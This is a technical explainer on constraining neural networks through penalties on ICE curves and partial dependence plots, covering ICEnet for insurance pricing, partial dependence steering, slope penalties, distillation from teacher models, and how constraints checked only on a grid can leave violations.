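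A renewal also changes several inputs at once, whereas an ICE curve changes only one. After a year without accidents, the driver and the car are both a year older and the bonus-malus score is lower. If the driver's ageing lowers the predicted frequency by 0.002, the car's ageing raises it by 0.003 and the better score lowers it by 0.004, the overall change in an additive model is −0.003. If the inputs interact, the change can differ from this sum. Smooth curves for each input make sudden jumps at renewal less likely, but an insurer would have to follow typical customers from one year to the next to see what they would pay.

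### Varying the weights

Richman and Wüthrich also examined how accuracy depends on the weights. They first trained a new network to reproduce the averaged predictions of the ten plain networks, a technique called distillation. This gave them a single network with nearly the accuracy of all ten. They then used its weights as the starting point for constrained training, with one common weight for every penalty. They repeated the training with that weight set to each power of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$. These are some of the results:

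| Common weight on the penalties | Loss on validation records | Loss on test records |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled network, before constrained training | 0.23232 | 0.23829 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23276 | 0.23856 |
| 0.001 | 0.23243 | 0.23837 |
| 1 | 0.23236 | 0.23840 |
| 10 | 0.23332 | 0.23947 |
| 100 | 0.23484 | 0.24099 |
| 1,000 | 0.23684 | 0.24375 |
| 100,000 | 0.24212 | 0.25018 |

Among the constrained networks, a weight of 1 gave the lowest loss on the validation records, the 5 percent of the training data set aside for choosing between models. It also gave nearly the lowest test loss, so an analyst could have found a good weight without looking at the test data. At this weight, the PDPs kept most of the features of the distilled network's PDPs but were smoother and less extreme.

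None of the constrained networks was more accurate than the distilled network they started from. The penalties may not be the cause, because the test loss was higher with a weight of 0.00001, where they have almost no influence, than with a weight of 1. Between those two weights, the loss varied from 0.23837 to 0.23856 without a clear trend, so the differences are probably due to further training on the noisy claims data. The penalties noticeably reduced accuracy only at weights of 10 and above.

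At the highest weights, the PDPs for bonus-malus, vehicle age and density became much flatter, while those for driver age and vehicle power still varied. Richman and Wüthrich expect very large weights to make every constrained curve either constant or strictly monotone, but their formulas do not require this. A parabola has a smoothness penalty of zero, and a steeply rising straight line incurs neither penalty. The flattening probably comes more from the network, whose output is the exponential of a piecewise linear function and so can produce a constant more easily than an exact line or parabola.

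A common weight of 100 raised the test loss to 0.24099. The hand-chosen weights were also 100 for monotonicity, but their mean loss was only 0.2388. They differed mainly in smoothness, where they were 1 or 10. This suggests that strong smoothing, rather than strong monotonicity constraints, causes most of the drop in accuracy. Richman and Wüthrich recommend choosing weights by combining a search on validation records with a visual check of the curves for many sample policies, since commercial and regulatory requirements are hard to express as a number. They also warn that badly chosen weights can leave the curves neither smooth nor monotone.

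### A constraint that is wrong

On the real data, nobody knows the true curves. The journal version of the article therefore adds a simulation with eight inputs and an average outcome of

$$0.5\,\big(x_1 + x_4x_5 + |x_3|\sin 2x_3\big) - 0.25\,x_2^2 + 0.125\,x_6x_5^2.$$

The last two inputs, $x_7$ and $x_8$, have no effect. The outcome also includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 1. Richman and Wüthrich applied a light smoothness penalty to all eight inputs and a light monotonicity penalty to $x_1$, whose true effect is a rising line. With these penalties, the test error was 1.0278, compared with 1.0287 for the plain network. They trained each network only once, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

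They then required the curves for $x_3$ to be monotone, with a weight of 100. The true curve for $x_3$ falls, rises and falls again between −2 and 2. Training produced a monotone PDP, but the test error rose to 1.1341. Noise accounts for 1.0 of the error, so the avoidable part rose from about 0.03 to 0.13. Unlike Wakasugi's experiment with false rules, this one measures the loss of accuracy, which is large enough for an analyst to notice when comparing the two networks on held-out data.

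An analyst might not notice a false rule about a less important input, or one that is false only for a small group. If claims became less frequent as density rose for a few hundred rural drivers, a constrained network would misprice their policies but barely change the average loss. Comparing predicted and actual claims within such groups is a better check than the overall test loss, although small groups have few claims to compare.

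Smoothing also did not remove a false effect in the simulation. Both networks had a PDP for $x_7$ that was not flat, even though $x_7$ has no effect. A smoothness penalty can turn a jagged false effect into a smooth one, which may look more convincing. Richman and Wüthrich conclude that analysts should ideally remove irrelevant inputs before applying ICEnet.

### Local ICEnet

Full ICE curves include many altered copies of drivers' records that could not describe real drivers. For example, a French driver needs many years without accidents to earn the lowest bonus-malus score, so no 18-year-old can have it. ICEnet still makes predictions for such cases and penalises any roughness in the curves that pass through them, which uses some of the network's flexibility on drivers who cannot exist.

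Local ICEnet computes only a short piece of each curve. For each constrained input, it uses the driver's actual value and the two grid values on each side, so a 40-year-old's curve for age would run from 38 to 42. For the youngest and oldest drivers, it uses the first or last five values on the grid. A third difference requires four predictions, so five values give two third differences and four first differences.

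Richman and Wüthrich introduced this version to reduce the computation, and it also keeps the pseudo-data close to real records, much as ALE does. Each record needs about 26 predictions instead of 384. Training took about 12 minutes without a GPU, as long as the full version took with one.

Local ICEnet's mean test loss over ten runs was 0.2386, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The full version's loss was slightly higher at 0.2388, as was the plain network's at 0.2387, but again the differences are within the variation between runs. Richman and Wüthrich report a loss of 0.2383 for both Local ICEnet and the plain network when they average the predictions of ten runs, although they write that Local ICEnet outperforms the plain network here too.

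The local version enforced the constraints less well. Its PDPs were a little less smooth, and while most inputs had better smoothness and monotonicity scores than in the plain network, bonus-malus and density were exceptions. The weights may explain this. For Local ICEnet, Richman and Wüthrich doubled the monotonicity weights from 100 to 200, but each curve now contributes far fewer steps:

| Input | Steps × weight, full version | Steps × weight, local version | Local as a share of full |
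|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus-malus score | 110 × 100 = 11,000 | 4 × 200 = 800 | 7% |
| Population density | 99 × 100 = 9,900 | 4 × 200 = 800 | 8% |
| Vehicle power | 11 × 100 = 1,100 | 4 × 200 = 800 | 73% |

If every step of a curve fell by the same amount, the local monotonicity penalty would be 7 percent of the full penalty for bonus-malus and 73 percent for vehicle power, which was not among the exceptions. The smoothness weights increased by a factor of 10 or 20, but the total smoothness penalty also fell most for bonus-malus and density. Higher weights for these two inputs might therefore have solved the problem.

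Another possible cause is that the local version penalises a part of the curve only if there are real records nearby. Few drivers have very high bonus-malus scores, so the penalty has little influence at those scores. That is reasonable if future customers will resemble past ones. An insurer that wants to expand into a new group would probably prefer the full version, since it also constrains predictions where data are sparse.

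### Later penalties in insurance

As of March 2026, Burning Cost reported that the code for ICEnet was available only in the article's supplementary material, not as an installable package. Burning Cost recommends ICEnet to insurers who need networks that are both smooth and monotone. For those who need only monotonicity, it recommends networks that are monotone by construction. Richman and Wüthrich acknowledge that their original experiments did not compare ICEnet with the method it would replace, a generalised linear model that actuaries had smoothed by hand.

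Later insurance papers have used similar penalties without computing ICE curves. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites ICEnet as an earlier use of a roughness penalty, but applies its own penalty to a model with a separate function for each input's main effect. The penalty is

$$\omega\sum_{s}\int\left|\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x^2}\right|dx,$$

where $s$ is one of these functions and $\omega$ is the weight. The software approximates the integral with differences between neighbouring values. Since the penalty uses second derivatives, it is zero only for straight lines, so it discourages a valley in the curve for driver age as well as a bump.

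The advantage is that each input has one curve to smooth instead of one per driver. With the grids from the French experiment, a training step would need 383 extra evaluations in total rather than 383 for each record. However, the penalty leaves out interactions because, according to the paper, too many penalty terms could make the predictions worse. If the model contains interactions, a driver's ICE curve can be rough even when every main effect is smooth. ICEnet penalises that roughness because it works with each driver's complete prediction.

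*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) drops the grid as well. Catastrophe bonds are investments that lose value if a specified disaster occurs, and theory implies that their price should fall with some inputs and rise with others. The training loss includes the average size of any slope in the wrong direction,

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max\left(0, \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x}\right)\right],$$

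for an input $x$ that should not raise the price $\hat C$. Here $\mu$ is the weight and $\nu$ is a probability distribution over all possible inputs, which the modeller chooses. ICEnet varies one input at a time in real records, so the customers in the data determine which cases it constrains. With $\nu$, the modeller decides this instead and can include combinations that no past record resembles.

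## Can a model be trained to match a given curve?

Training can pull a new model's curves toward a target instead of only penalising wrong shapes. The target can come from a formula that an expert knows the effect follows, or from an existing model whose curves are worth copying.

### A formula with unknown numbers

Concrete gets stronger with age, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, roughly like a logarithm. Someone who knows this may still not know how much strength a particular set of mixes gains. Claes and colleagues designed partial dependence steering for such cases. The expert supplies a formula with unknown numbers in it, for instance

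$$t_\phi(\text{age}) = \phi_0 \ln(\text{age}) + \phi_1,$$

and the training estimates $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ along with the network's weights $\theta$. The loss is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar f_\theta(z_k) - t_\phi(z_k)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f_\theta$ is the network's PDP, the $z_k$ are the values at which it should match the formula, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

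With $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$, one formula covers both additive and multiplicative effects. The average contribution of the other inputs goes into $\phi_1$ if the effect is additive and into $\phi_0$ if it is multiplicative.

Training alternates between the network and the formula:

1. Fit the formula directly to the outcomes, ignoring all the other inputs.
2. Hold the formula fixed and train the network on the loss above for 50 passes through the data.
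3. Hold the network fixed and adjust $\phi$ to bring the formula closer to the network's PDP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 1,000 passes in total, and keep the version of the network with the lowest prediction error.

Step 1 can produce a poor initial formula. If the older samples also contain more cement, the formula will at first include the effect of cement in the effect of age. Step 3 can correct this because the PDP holds cement fixed, but Claes and colleagues note that a poor fit would probably hurt the model, and they plan to test other starting points.

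The analyst also has to choose the values $z_k$, either by taking those that occur in the training data or by spacing them evenly over a range. For even spacing, these experiments used 256 values for one input or a 25 by 25 grid for two. The range can extend beyond the data because the penalty doesn't involve outcomes.

Each height of the PDP requires a prediction for every record, so 256 heights and 300 records take 76,800 predictions. Claes and colleagues suggest averaging over a random subset of $n$ records to save time and point out that this average is still an unbiased estimate of the PDP. But the loss squares its distance from the target, and the expected value of the square is

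$$\big(\bar f_\theta(z_k) - t_\phi(z_k)\big)^2 + \frac{s_k^2}{n},$$

where $s_k^2$ is the variance of the ICE curves' heights at $z_k$. With a small $n$, the penalty therefore also shrinks the differences between individuals, including harmless differences in level.

### Four tests with few records

Claes and colleagues compared steered networks with ordinary ones on two simulated problems and two real datasets. For each, they also tested extrapolation, with part of the steered input's range missing from the training data but present in the test data.

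| Problem | Form of the target | Training records | Missing from training in the extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's simulated function | Sine of a product of two inputs | 300, 150 or 50 | First input above 0.75 |
| Simulated product | $x_1^3\cos(\phi x_1)$ | 300, 150 or 50 | $x_1$ below −1.25 or above 1.25 |
| Strength of concrete | Logarithm of age | 100, 50 or 25 | Age above 15 days |
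| pH of inland waters | Logarithm of alkalinity | 100, 50 or 25 | Alkalinity above 250 microequivalents per litre |

Friedman's function is

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_1X_2) + 20(X_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10X_4 + 5X_5 + \varepsilon,$$

with five more inputs that have no effect. Claes and colleagues steered the joint PDP of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which is a surface instead of a curve. At all three sample sizes, steering reduced both the prediction error on 10,000 test records and the distance between the network's PDP and the true one. Evenly spaced values with estimated $\phi$ did about as well as observed values with the true $\phi$, and better when there were only 50 records. Fifty random points leave large gaps in a square, so covering the gaps was worth more than knowing the exact numbers.

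Steering helped only where an ordinary network had trouble. It made very little difference for $X_4$ and $X_5$, whose effects are straight lines, because the ordinary network learned them from just 50 records. For $X_3$, the ordinary network trained on 50 records had a straight PDP, although the true one is a parabola.

The product problem is

$$Y = 15X_1^3\cos(\pi X_1)\,\frac{(X_2-1)^2}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

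with inputs that have a correlation of 0.5. A network steered at observed values and trained on 50 records had about the same test error as an ordinary network trained on 300. Steering at evenly spaced values reduced the error much further. On the two real datasets, steering also helped most with the smallest samples, and with 100 records of concrete the ordinary network caught up.

The two ways of choosing $z_k$ differed most clearly in the extrapolation tests. With evenly spaced values, networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old predicted the strength of 706 older samples almost as well as networks trained on all ages. The water data gave a similar result, although the training data stopped at an alkalinity of 250 and typical values run up to 8,000. Steering at observed values produced the worst models on the water data, and on concrete it beat the ordinary network only with 100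 records.

These results depend on the formula holding where there are no data, which the training records can't confirm. The formula's parameters are also estimated only from the range that the data cover. When Claes and colleagues removed records with $X_3$ above 0.75 and trained on 50 of the rest, the estimated parabola was poor, and so was the PDP that training matched to it.

Two other methods in the comparison add the expert's formula to a neural network's output. They did best on Friedman's function, which is a sum, but were only slightly better than an ordinary network on the product problem. One of them, APHYNITY, did no better than an ordinary network on the older concrete. Its network also receives the age as an input, so past 15 days it can probably distort the formula's logarithm. The comparison does not include the simpler method of giving an ordinary network $\ln(\text{age})$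 as an input instead of age.

### When the formula is wrong

Claes and colleagues tested two wrong formulas. For Friedman's function, they replaced $\sin(\pi u)$, where $u = X_1X_2$, with a sum of three sine and three cosine waves that repeat each time $u$ increases by 1. This sum can't equal the true function, but steering toward it still beat ordinary training at every sample size. With 50 records, it also beat steering toward the correct formula when that formula's numbers were estimated, because the wrong formula has no frequency to estimate.

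The error in this formula was small, though. On the interval from 0 to 1, the true function has the expansion

$$\sin(\pi u) = \frac{2}{\pi} - \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{l=1}^{\infty}\frac{\cos(2\pi l u)}{4l^2 - 1}.$$

Stopping after three cosines leaves an error of at most $\frac{4}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{14} \approx 0.09$, or 9 percent of the function's height.

For concrete, they replaced the logarithm with a square root, which also rises ever more slowly. Within the range of the data, this removed the benefit of steering. In the extrapolation test, the square root did almost as well as the logarithm, which is surprising at first sight. Suppose we scale both formulas so that strength increases by 10 units between day 1 and day 15:

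| Increase in strength since day 1 | Day 15 | Day 28 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 10 | 12.3 | 21.8 |
| Square root | 10 | 14.9 | 63.0 |

The two are close at 28 days, a standard age for testing concrete, but far apart after a year. If most of the older samples were only a few weeks old, the wrong formula would do almost as well on the test as the right one. Step 3 may also have corrected the scale.

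Claes and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 according to validation error, so they could reduce the influence of a bad formula but not remove it.

### A target for every individual

What it would take to steer ICE curves instead of their average follows from the definitions, though as a derivation and not a published result. The obvious version gives everyone the same target $t$ and lets each person have their own intercept $a_i$:

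$$f(x_S, x_{Ci}) = t(x_S) + a_i.$$

Two people with the same values for the other inputs have the same ICE curve, so $a_i$ can depend only on $x_{Ci}$. The model is then $t(x_S) + a(x_C)$, which is additive in the steered input. If a penalty enforces this form exactly, it removes every interaction with that input, including real ones.

The product problem contains such an interaction. Each person's true ICE curve for $X_1$ is $15X_1^3\cos(\pi X_1)$ multiplied by a personal factor $c_i = (x_{2i}-1)^2/2$, which averages 0.75:

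| | Person with $X_2 = 1$ | Person with $X_2 = 0$ | Person with $X_2 = -1$ | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Change as $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | −7.5 | −30 | −11.25 |

Training the model to match a target partial dependence plot (PDP) allows all three curves. Giving everyone the same target curve, with a separate intercept for each person, would force a change of −11.25 on each of them. The method that worked well on this problem would therefore fail if someone applied it to individuals this way.

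Targets for individuals therefore have to vary. If an expert knows the shape of the effect but not its size for each person, we can let every curve be $a_i + b_i\,t(x_S)$. For one person, the smallest sum of squared differences over all choices of $a_i$ and $b_i$ is

$$P_i = (1 - r_i^2)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_i(z_k) - \bar f_i\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average height of the curve and $r_i$ is its correlation with the target over the grid. All three curves in the table have a penalty of zero. So does an upside-down copy of the target, and so does a model whose curves are all flat, so this penalty would need to be combined with one on the PDP, which fixes the average size of the effect.

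Even then, it allows only interactions that stretch, shrink or flip one shape. The curves for strong and weak wines differed in shape, so an expert would have to draw a separate curve for each group and know where the groups divide.

### Matching slopes at real records

Kancheti and colleagues also start from an expert's belief about an average effect, but their penalty applies to individuals. For one input and one output, it is

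$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; |f_i'(x_{Si}) - t'(x_{Si})| - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $x_{Si}$ is the individual's real value and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The penalty compares the slope of each ICE curve with the slope of the target at a single point, the one where the real record lies. It needs no pseudo-data, so it is cheap. On the Boston housing data, training took 40.4 seconds instead of 36.0, a much smaller increase than with Wakasugi's grids.

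The penalty is stricter than the expert's assertion in one respect. It requires each person's slope to match the target, even if the average slope already does, so it discourages interactions, just as a common target for ICE curves does.

In another respect it demands less. Take the model

$$f(x_S, x_C) = x_S + (x_S - x_C)^2$$

and suppose that $x_S$ and $x_C$ are equal in every real record. The slope in $x_S$ is $1 + 2(x_S - x_C)$, which is 1 at every record, so a target slope of 1 gives a penalty of zero. Yet all the ICE curves are parabolas. An ALE curve, which also relies on small changes to real records, would be a straight line with slope 1. With correlated inputs, the penalty is therefore closer to a constraint on ALE than to one on the PDP, although Kancheti and colleagues define the average direct effect in the same way as a centred PDP.

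In the Boston experiment, the network predicted whether homes in a tract were worth more than average. The training constraints required the effect of the number of rooms to rise and the effects of crime and, above a threshold, air pollution to fall. For rooms, the root-mean-square distance between the learned effect and the target fell from 0.994 to 0.036, while accuracy on test records fell from 88.2 to 85.3 percent. Accuracy on validation records had determined how steep the targets were, so the distance measures how closely the learned effect matched the target, not whether the target was right.

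Accuracy is also a weak check on whether the target curve is correct. In a simulation where the true slope was 2, Kancheti and colleagues tried target slopes from 1 to 3. The correct slope gave the highest accuracy, 87.6 percent, but a slope of 1 gave 86.95 percent, almost the same as the 87.0 percent without a target.

### Curves from another model

A fitted model can supply a different curve for every individual, which few experts can do. Claes and colleagues mention replacing the expert's formula with an approximation from a fitted model, but again only for the average curve.

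Richman and Wüthrich used distillation to create a starting network for ICEnet. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model trained to reproduce them is the student. In the standard version, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes it, the loss combines the student's error on the real outcomes with its distance from the teacher's predictions for the same records. Each point on a teacher's ICE curve is also a prediction, but for a copy of a record with one input changed. Matching the curves is therefore distillation on inputs that the analyst has chosen:

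$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f^{\text{student}}(z_k, x_{Ci}) - f^{\text{teacher}}(z_k, x_{Ci})\big)^2.$$

The choice of inputs determines what the student learns. Suppose the teacher is $f = x_Sx_C$ and the data contain two people, A with both inputs equal to 1 and B with both equal to −1. The teacher predicts 1 for each of them. Here is one student that achieves a perfect match for each kind of target:

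| Model | Formula | A's ICE curve at −1, 0, 1 | B's ICE curve at −1, 0, 1 | PDP at −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | $x_Sx_C$ | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Student of the real predictions | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Student of the PDP | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Student of the ICE curves | $x_Sx_C$ | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

A student can thus agree with its teacher on every real record and have entirely different curves. Agreement is usually judged on real records. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most simple models built to imitate complex ones only have to agree with the teacher on a finite set of cases. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) measures agreement both on the dataset and on artificial variations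 around a record. Comparing ICE curves would also check agreement on artificial variations.

The student's form limits what it can learn from the curves. An additive student has curves $a_i + g(x_S)$, which all share the shape $g$. If the intercepts $a_i$ are free, the $g$ that minimises the squared distance from all the teacher's ICE curves is the teacher's PDP, up to a constant. The student therefore learns only the average effect, even when it is trained on every individual curve.

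ICE curves don't cover every combination of inputs either. With 1,000 records, ten inputs and 20 grid values per input, they contain 200,000 points, whereas the full grid has about ten trillion combinations. Each point on an ICE curve differs from a real record in at most one input, so the curves give the student no direct information about how the teacher's output changes when two inputs change together.

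Some teachers can supply slopes as well as predictions. In *Helix-FNO* (2026), the teacher is a detailed physical simulation that can label any number of inputs. Software can also differentiate the simulation, so training could penalise differences between the student's slopes and the teacher's. Applied at real records, this penalty matches the slope of each ICE curve at one point, as the method of Kancheti and colleagues does, but with a separate target for each individual.

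### What existing methods pass on

With the R package midr, Asashiba and colleagues fit a student model to a teacher model's predictions. The student is made of one function for each input and one for each pair of inputs, chosen to minimise the squared distance from the teacher's predictions on the observed records. They tested the method with a neural network as the teacher, trained on 2,000 records from Friedman's function. The student reproduced all but 0.12 percent of the variation in the network's predictions on those records and all but 0.53 percent on new ones.

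The package draws the ICE curves from the student after distillation, so the student is not trained to match them. Asashiba and colleagues consider it an advantage that two teachers with the same predictions on all realistic inputs get the same explanation. In the earlier example of floor area in square metres and square feet, the student would be the same whichever measurement the teacher used. Its ICE curves can sensibly describe realistic cases, but someone who wants to know what the teacher would do with a mistyped area has to draw the curves from the teacher.

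Average effects are what Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, transfer. Their method, maidrr, turns a black-box insurance model into a generalised linear model that a regulator can read as a table. It computes the teacher's PDP for each input, puts values with similar heights into one group, and fits the linear model to the groups. The number of groups $k$ minimises

$$\sum_{q} w_q\,(\bar f_q - \tilde f_q)^2 + \lambda\log_{10} k,$$

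where $\bar f_q$ is the PDP at value $q$, $\tilde f_q$ is the average PDP in its group and $w_q$ is the share of records with that value. For example, take three equally common regions with PDP heights of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.20 claims per year, and let $\lambda = 0.001$. One group costs 0.0020, three groups cost 0.0005, and two groups, with the first two regions together, cost 0.0003. The method therefore chooses two.

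The final model learns from the real claims, so the teacher affects only the grouping and the choice of interactions. On six motor insurance portfolios, the linear models' error was on average 0.64 percent higher than that of the boosted trees they replaced, and they reproduced 90 percent of the variation in the trees' predictions. Two simpler students, a small decision tree and a linear model without groups, reproduced only 78 and 75 percent, even though Henckaerts and colleagues had trained them directly on the teacher's predictions. This is probably due more to the students than to the targets, since a tree of depth four and a model with straight-line effects can't follow boosted trees closely whatever they learn from.

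Relying on averages can hide interactions, as in the simulation with the X-shaped plot, where the PDPs for $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both nearly flat. If maidrr puts all the values of an input into one group, it drops that input, and it looks for interactions only among the inputs that remain. It could therefore discard both $X_2$ and $X_3$ without examining the interaction that accounts for most of the outcome. Insurance data are unlikely to be so extreme, but an analyst could look at the ICE curves of each dropped input before accepting the result.

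*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to training one model to match another's individual curves. The teachers are language models that predict a restaurant review's star rating. Measuring how the predicted rating depends on the food requires changing what the review says about food and nothing else, which can't be done by overwriting one cell, as it could in a table. The paper therefore uses a dataset in which people had rewritten 2,299 reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance, for a total of 15,089 texts.

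The student receives the original review $x$ and a marker for the requested change $c$, such as "food becomes negative". Its loss is a weighted sum of

$$\ell\big(f^{\text{teacher}}(x),\, f^{\text{student}}(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell\big(f^{\text{teacher}}(\tilde x_c),\, f^{\text{student}}(x, c)\big),$$

where $\tilde x_c$ is the rewritten review and $\ell$ measures the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. The student thus learns to predict what the teacher would do with a text that the student never sees. The teacher's outputs for one review with food negative, not mentioned and positive are in effect an ICE curve with three grid values, except that a human editor holds the rest of the text only roughly constant.

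For a teacher based on the language model BERT, the average error in the predicted change was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. When Wu and colleagues replaced the rewritten texts with other real reviews that differed only in the chosen opinion, the error rose to 0.63, so the quality of the copies matters. An existing method that received the same rewritten texts, but didn't have to match the teacher's response to each change, improved only from 0.74 to 0.73. The student also rated the original reviews about as well as its teacher did.

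When a treatment has only two values, each person's centred ICE curve reduces to one number, the change in the prediction from untreated to treated. *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests* (2024) fits a single decision tree to numbers of this kind. They come from a causal forest, which estimates each person's treatment effect directly instead of subtracting two predictions.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no work that trains a student model on a teacher's full ICE curves for inputs with many values, though such work may exist elsewhere. The most similar method is one from 2018 by Sen and co-authors, which Kancheti and colleagues describe. It changes one feature of a record, gets the correct label for the new point from an oracle model, and adds the point to the training data.

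Anyone who trains a student on full curves has to decide how far along each curve to trust the teacher. In the simulation with an empty quadrant, a student trained with equal weight on every grid value would copy the forest's extrapolations as closely as its predictions that are based on hundreds of records.

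## Does a penalty on sampled curves guarantee the behaviour wanted?

A penalty on sampled ICE curves does not guarantee that the trained model's curves will have the required shape. Training checks the curves only at the grid values and only for the records in the training data. Training also leaves a violation in place if removing it would increase the prediction error more than it would reduce the penalty. Analysts who need certainty can search a trained network for violations or choose a type of model that cannot violate the requirement.

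### Where violations remain

As an invented example, suppose that a network predicts house prices in a district from the average number of rooms and other inputs. A penalty discourages falls between neighbouring grid values at 5, 6, 7 and 8 rooms. One district's curve looks like this:

| Average number of rooms | 5 | 6 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the grid | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
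| Predicted price, in thousands of dollars | 18 | 20 | 24 | 19 | 26 | 36 |

The predictions on the grid are 18, 20, 26 and 36, so the penalty is zero, but the predicted price falls by 5,000 dollars between 6.25 and 6.75 rooms. A plot on the same grid would not show the fall. Adding 6.5 to the grid would not reveal it either, because the prediction there is 21.5 if the curve is straight between the listed points, which is still between 20 and 26. *GC-ART* (2026), a paper on correcting the lighting in images, penalises falls on a grid of 32 values and acknowledges that this does not guarantee a monotone curve.

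A finer grid limits the size of a hidden fall. Let $h$ be the distance between two neighbouring grid values, $r$ the rise in the prediction from one to the other, and $L$ the steepest slope the curve can have in either direction. If the curve falls by $D$ somewhere in between, it also has to rise by $r + D$, so it moves up and down by at least $r + 2D$ in total. That total cannot exceed $Lh$, and therefore

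$$D \le \frac{Lh - r}{2}.$$

Halving $h$ roughly halves the limit, but the limit reaches zero only where the curve rises at its steepest possible slope throughout. The problem does not arise for an input such as age in whole years if the grid includes every year.

Training does not check the curves of people outside the training data. Suppose each person's curve is a straight line with slope $4(x_C - 1.5)^2 - 0.5$, where $x_C$ is another input. If everyone in the training data has an $x_C$ of 1 or 2, all their slopes are +0.5 and the penalty is zero. But a new person with an $x_C$ of 1.5 has a slope of −0.5.

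Even on the grid, a squared penalty usually shrinks a violation that the data favour but doesn't remove it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) reports that its original penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so its training procedure adds a small positive constant.

In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) simulated sequences of 24 values, such as a borrower's use of credit over time, in which a higher value never lowers the true risk. Tan raised values in the sequences and counted a violation whenever a network's predicted risk fell. Ordinary networks had violations in 38.5 to 40.4 percent of the tests, and networks trained with a penalty had them in 34.5 to 35.6 percent. Networks that were monotone by construction had none in 128,724 tests each.

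Those percentages are higher than the rate to expect from ordinary changes, because many of the tests deliberately searched for violations. For randomly chosen increases in one of the two settings, the two networks had violation rates of 6.3 and 6.7 percent with the penalty and 9.5 and 13.7 percent without it. Tan also used only one penalty weight, and a heavier penalty would probably have left fewer violations. Some of the violations may be too small to matter, because Tan counted every fall larger than rounding error.

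### Penalising slopes at real records

In place of whole curves, Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, penalise slopes in the wrong direction at the training records. For a set $M$ of inputs that should raise the prediction, they add

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; -\sum_{j \in M}\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}_i)}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

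to the loss. This needs no pseudo-data, but it constrains each ICE curve only at the person's actual value. The formula also adds up the slopes before checking their sign. If the prediction rises with education at a slope of 3 and falls with working hours at a slope of −2, the sum is +1 and the penalty is zero.

They compared the method with a lattice network, which guarantees monotonicity, and counted the people whose ICE curve never moved in the wrong direction from one grid value to the next. One task was to predict from census data whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, where more education should raise the probability. The other was to predict whether airline customers would buy an extra, where a higher price should lower the probability of a purchase.

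| | Census: AUC | Census: monotone curves | Census: run time | Airline: AUC | Airline: monotone curves | Airline: run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | 0.908 | 85.6% | 338 s | 0.722 | 98.5% | 1,375 s |
| Lattice network | 0.917 | 100% | 5,586 s | 0.708 | 100% | 7,770 s |

The penalty left about one person in seven with a curve that fell somewhere as education increased. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these falls may reflect real patterns, because the correlation between education and income is only 0.33. But a relationship that always rises can have a correlation that low if the outcome is noisy enough, so this isn't good evidence. The penalty's speed advantage over the lattice network depends on the size of the network. A smaller network took 277 seconds on the airline data, a fifth of the time the penalty took, and had an AUC of 0.709.

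### A reference line through different people

*DIM* measures violations against a straight line. For each minibatch, the method fits the line that best predicts the network's outputs from the constrained input. It then sorts the people by their predictions and compares each person with the next. If the line rises more than the prediction does, the method adds the square of the shortfall to the penalty.

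The line runs through different people, whereas an ICE curve follows one person. Take an invented model that adds the constrained input to a contribution from the other inputs, so that every ICE curve rises with a slope of 1. With the three people below, the reference line has a slope of 1.25:

| Person | Constrained input | Contribution of other inputs | Prediction | Rise along the line | Rise in prediction | Shortfall |
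|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |

The penalty is $1.5^2/3 = 0.75$, although no curve falls anywhere. If the model instead predicts minus the constrained input for everyone, every curve falls, but the line fits the predictions perfectly and the penalty is zero. The published formula does not require the line to rise, so the penalty pulls predictions toward a straight-line relationship with the input, in whichever direction the network has already learned.

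*DIM* ran experiments on 5,000 simulated records and on 67,498 pairs of Chicago districts, for which the networks predicted the number of ride-hailing trips. It constrained one input at a time in four types of network and tried five penalty weights. On the Chicago data, the best weight lowered the mean squared error in 19 of 20 combinations of network and input, by up to 36 percent, but the mean absolute error rose in eight of the 20.

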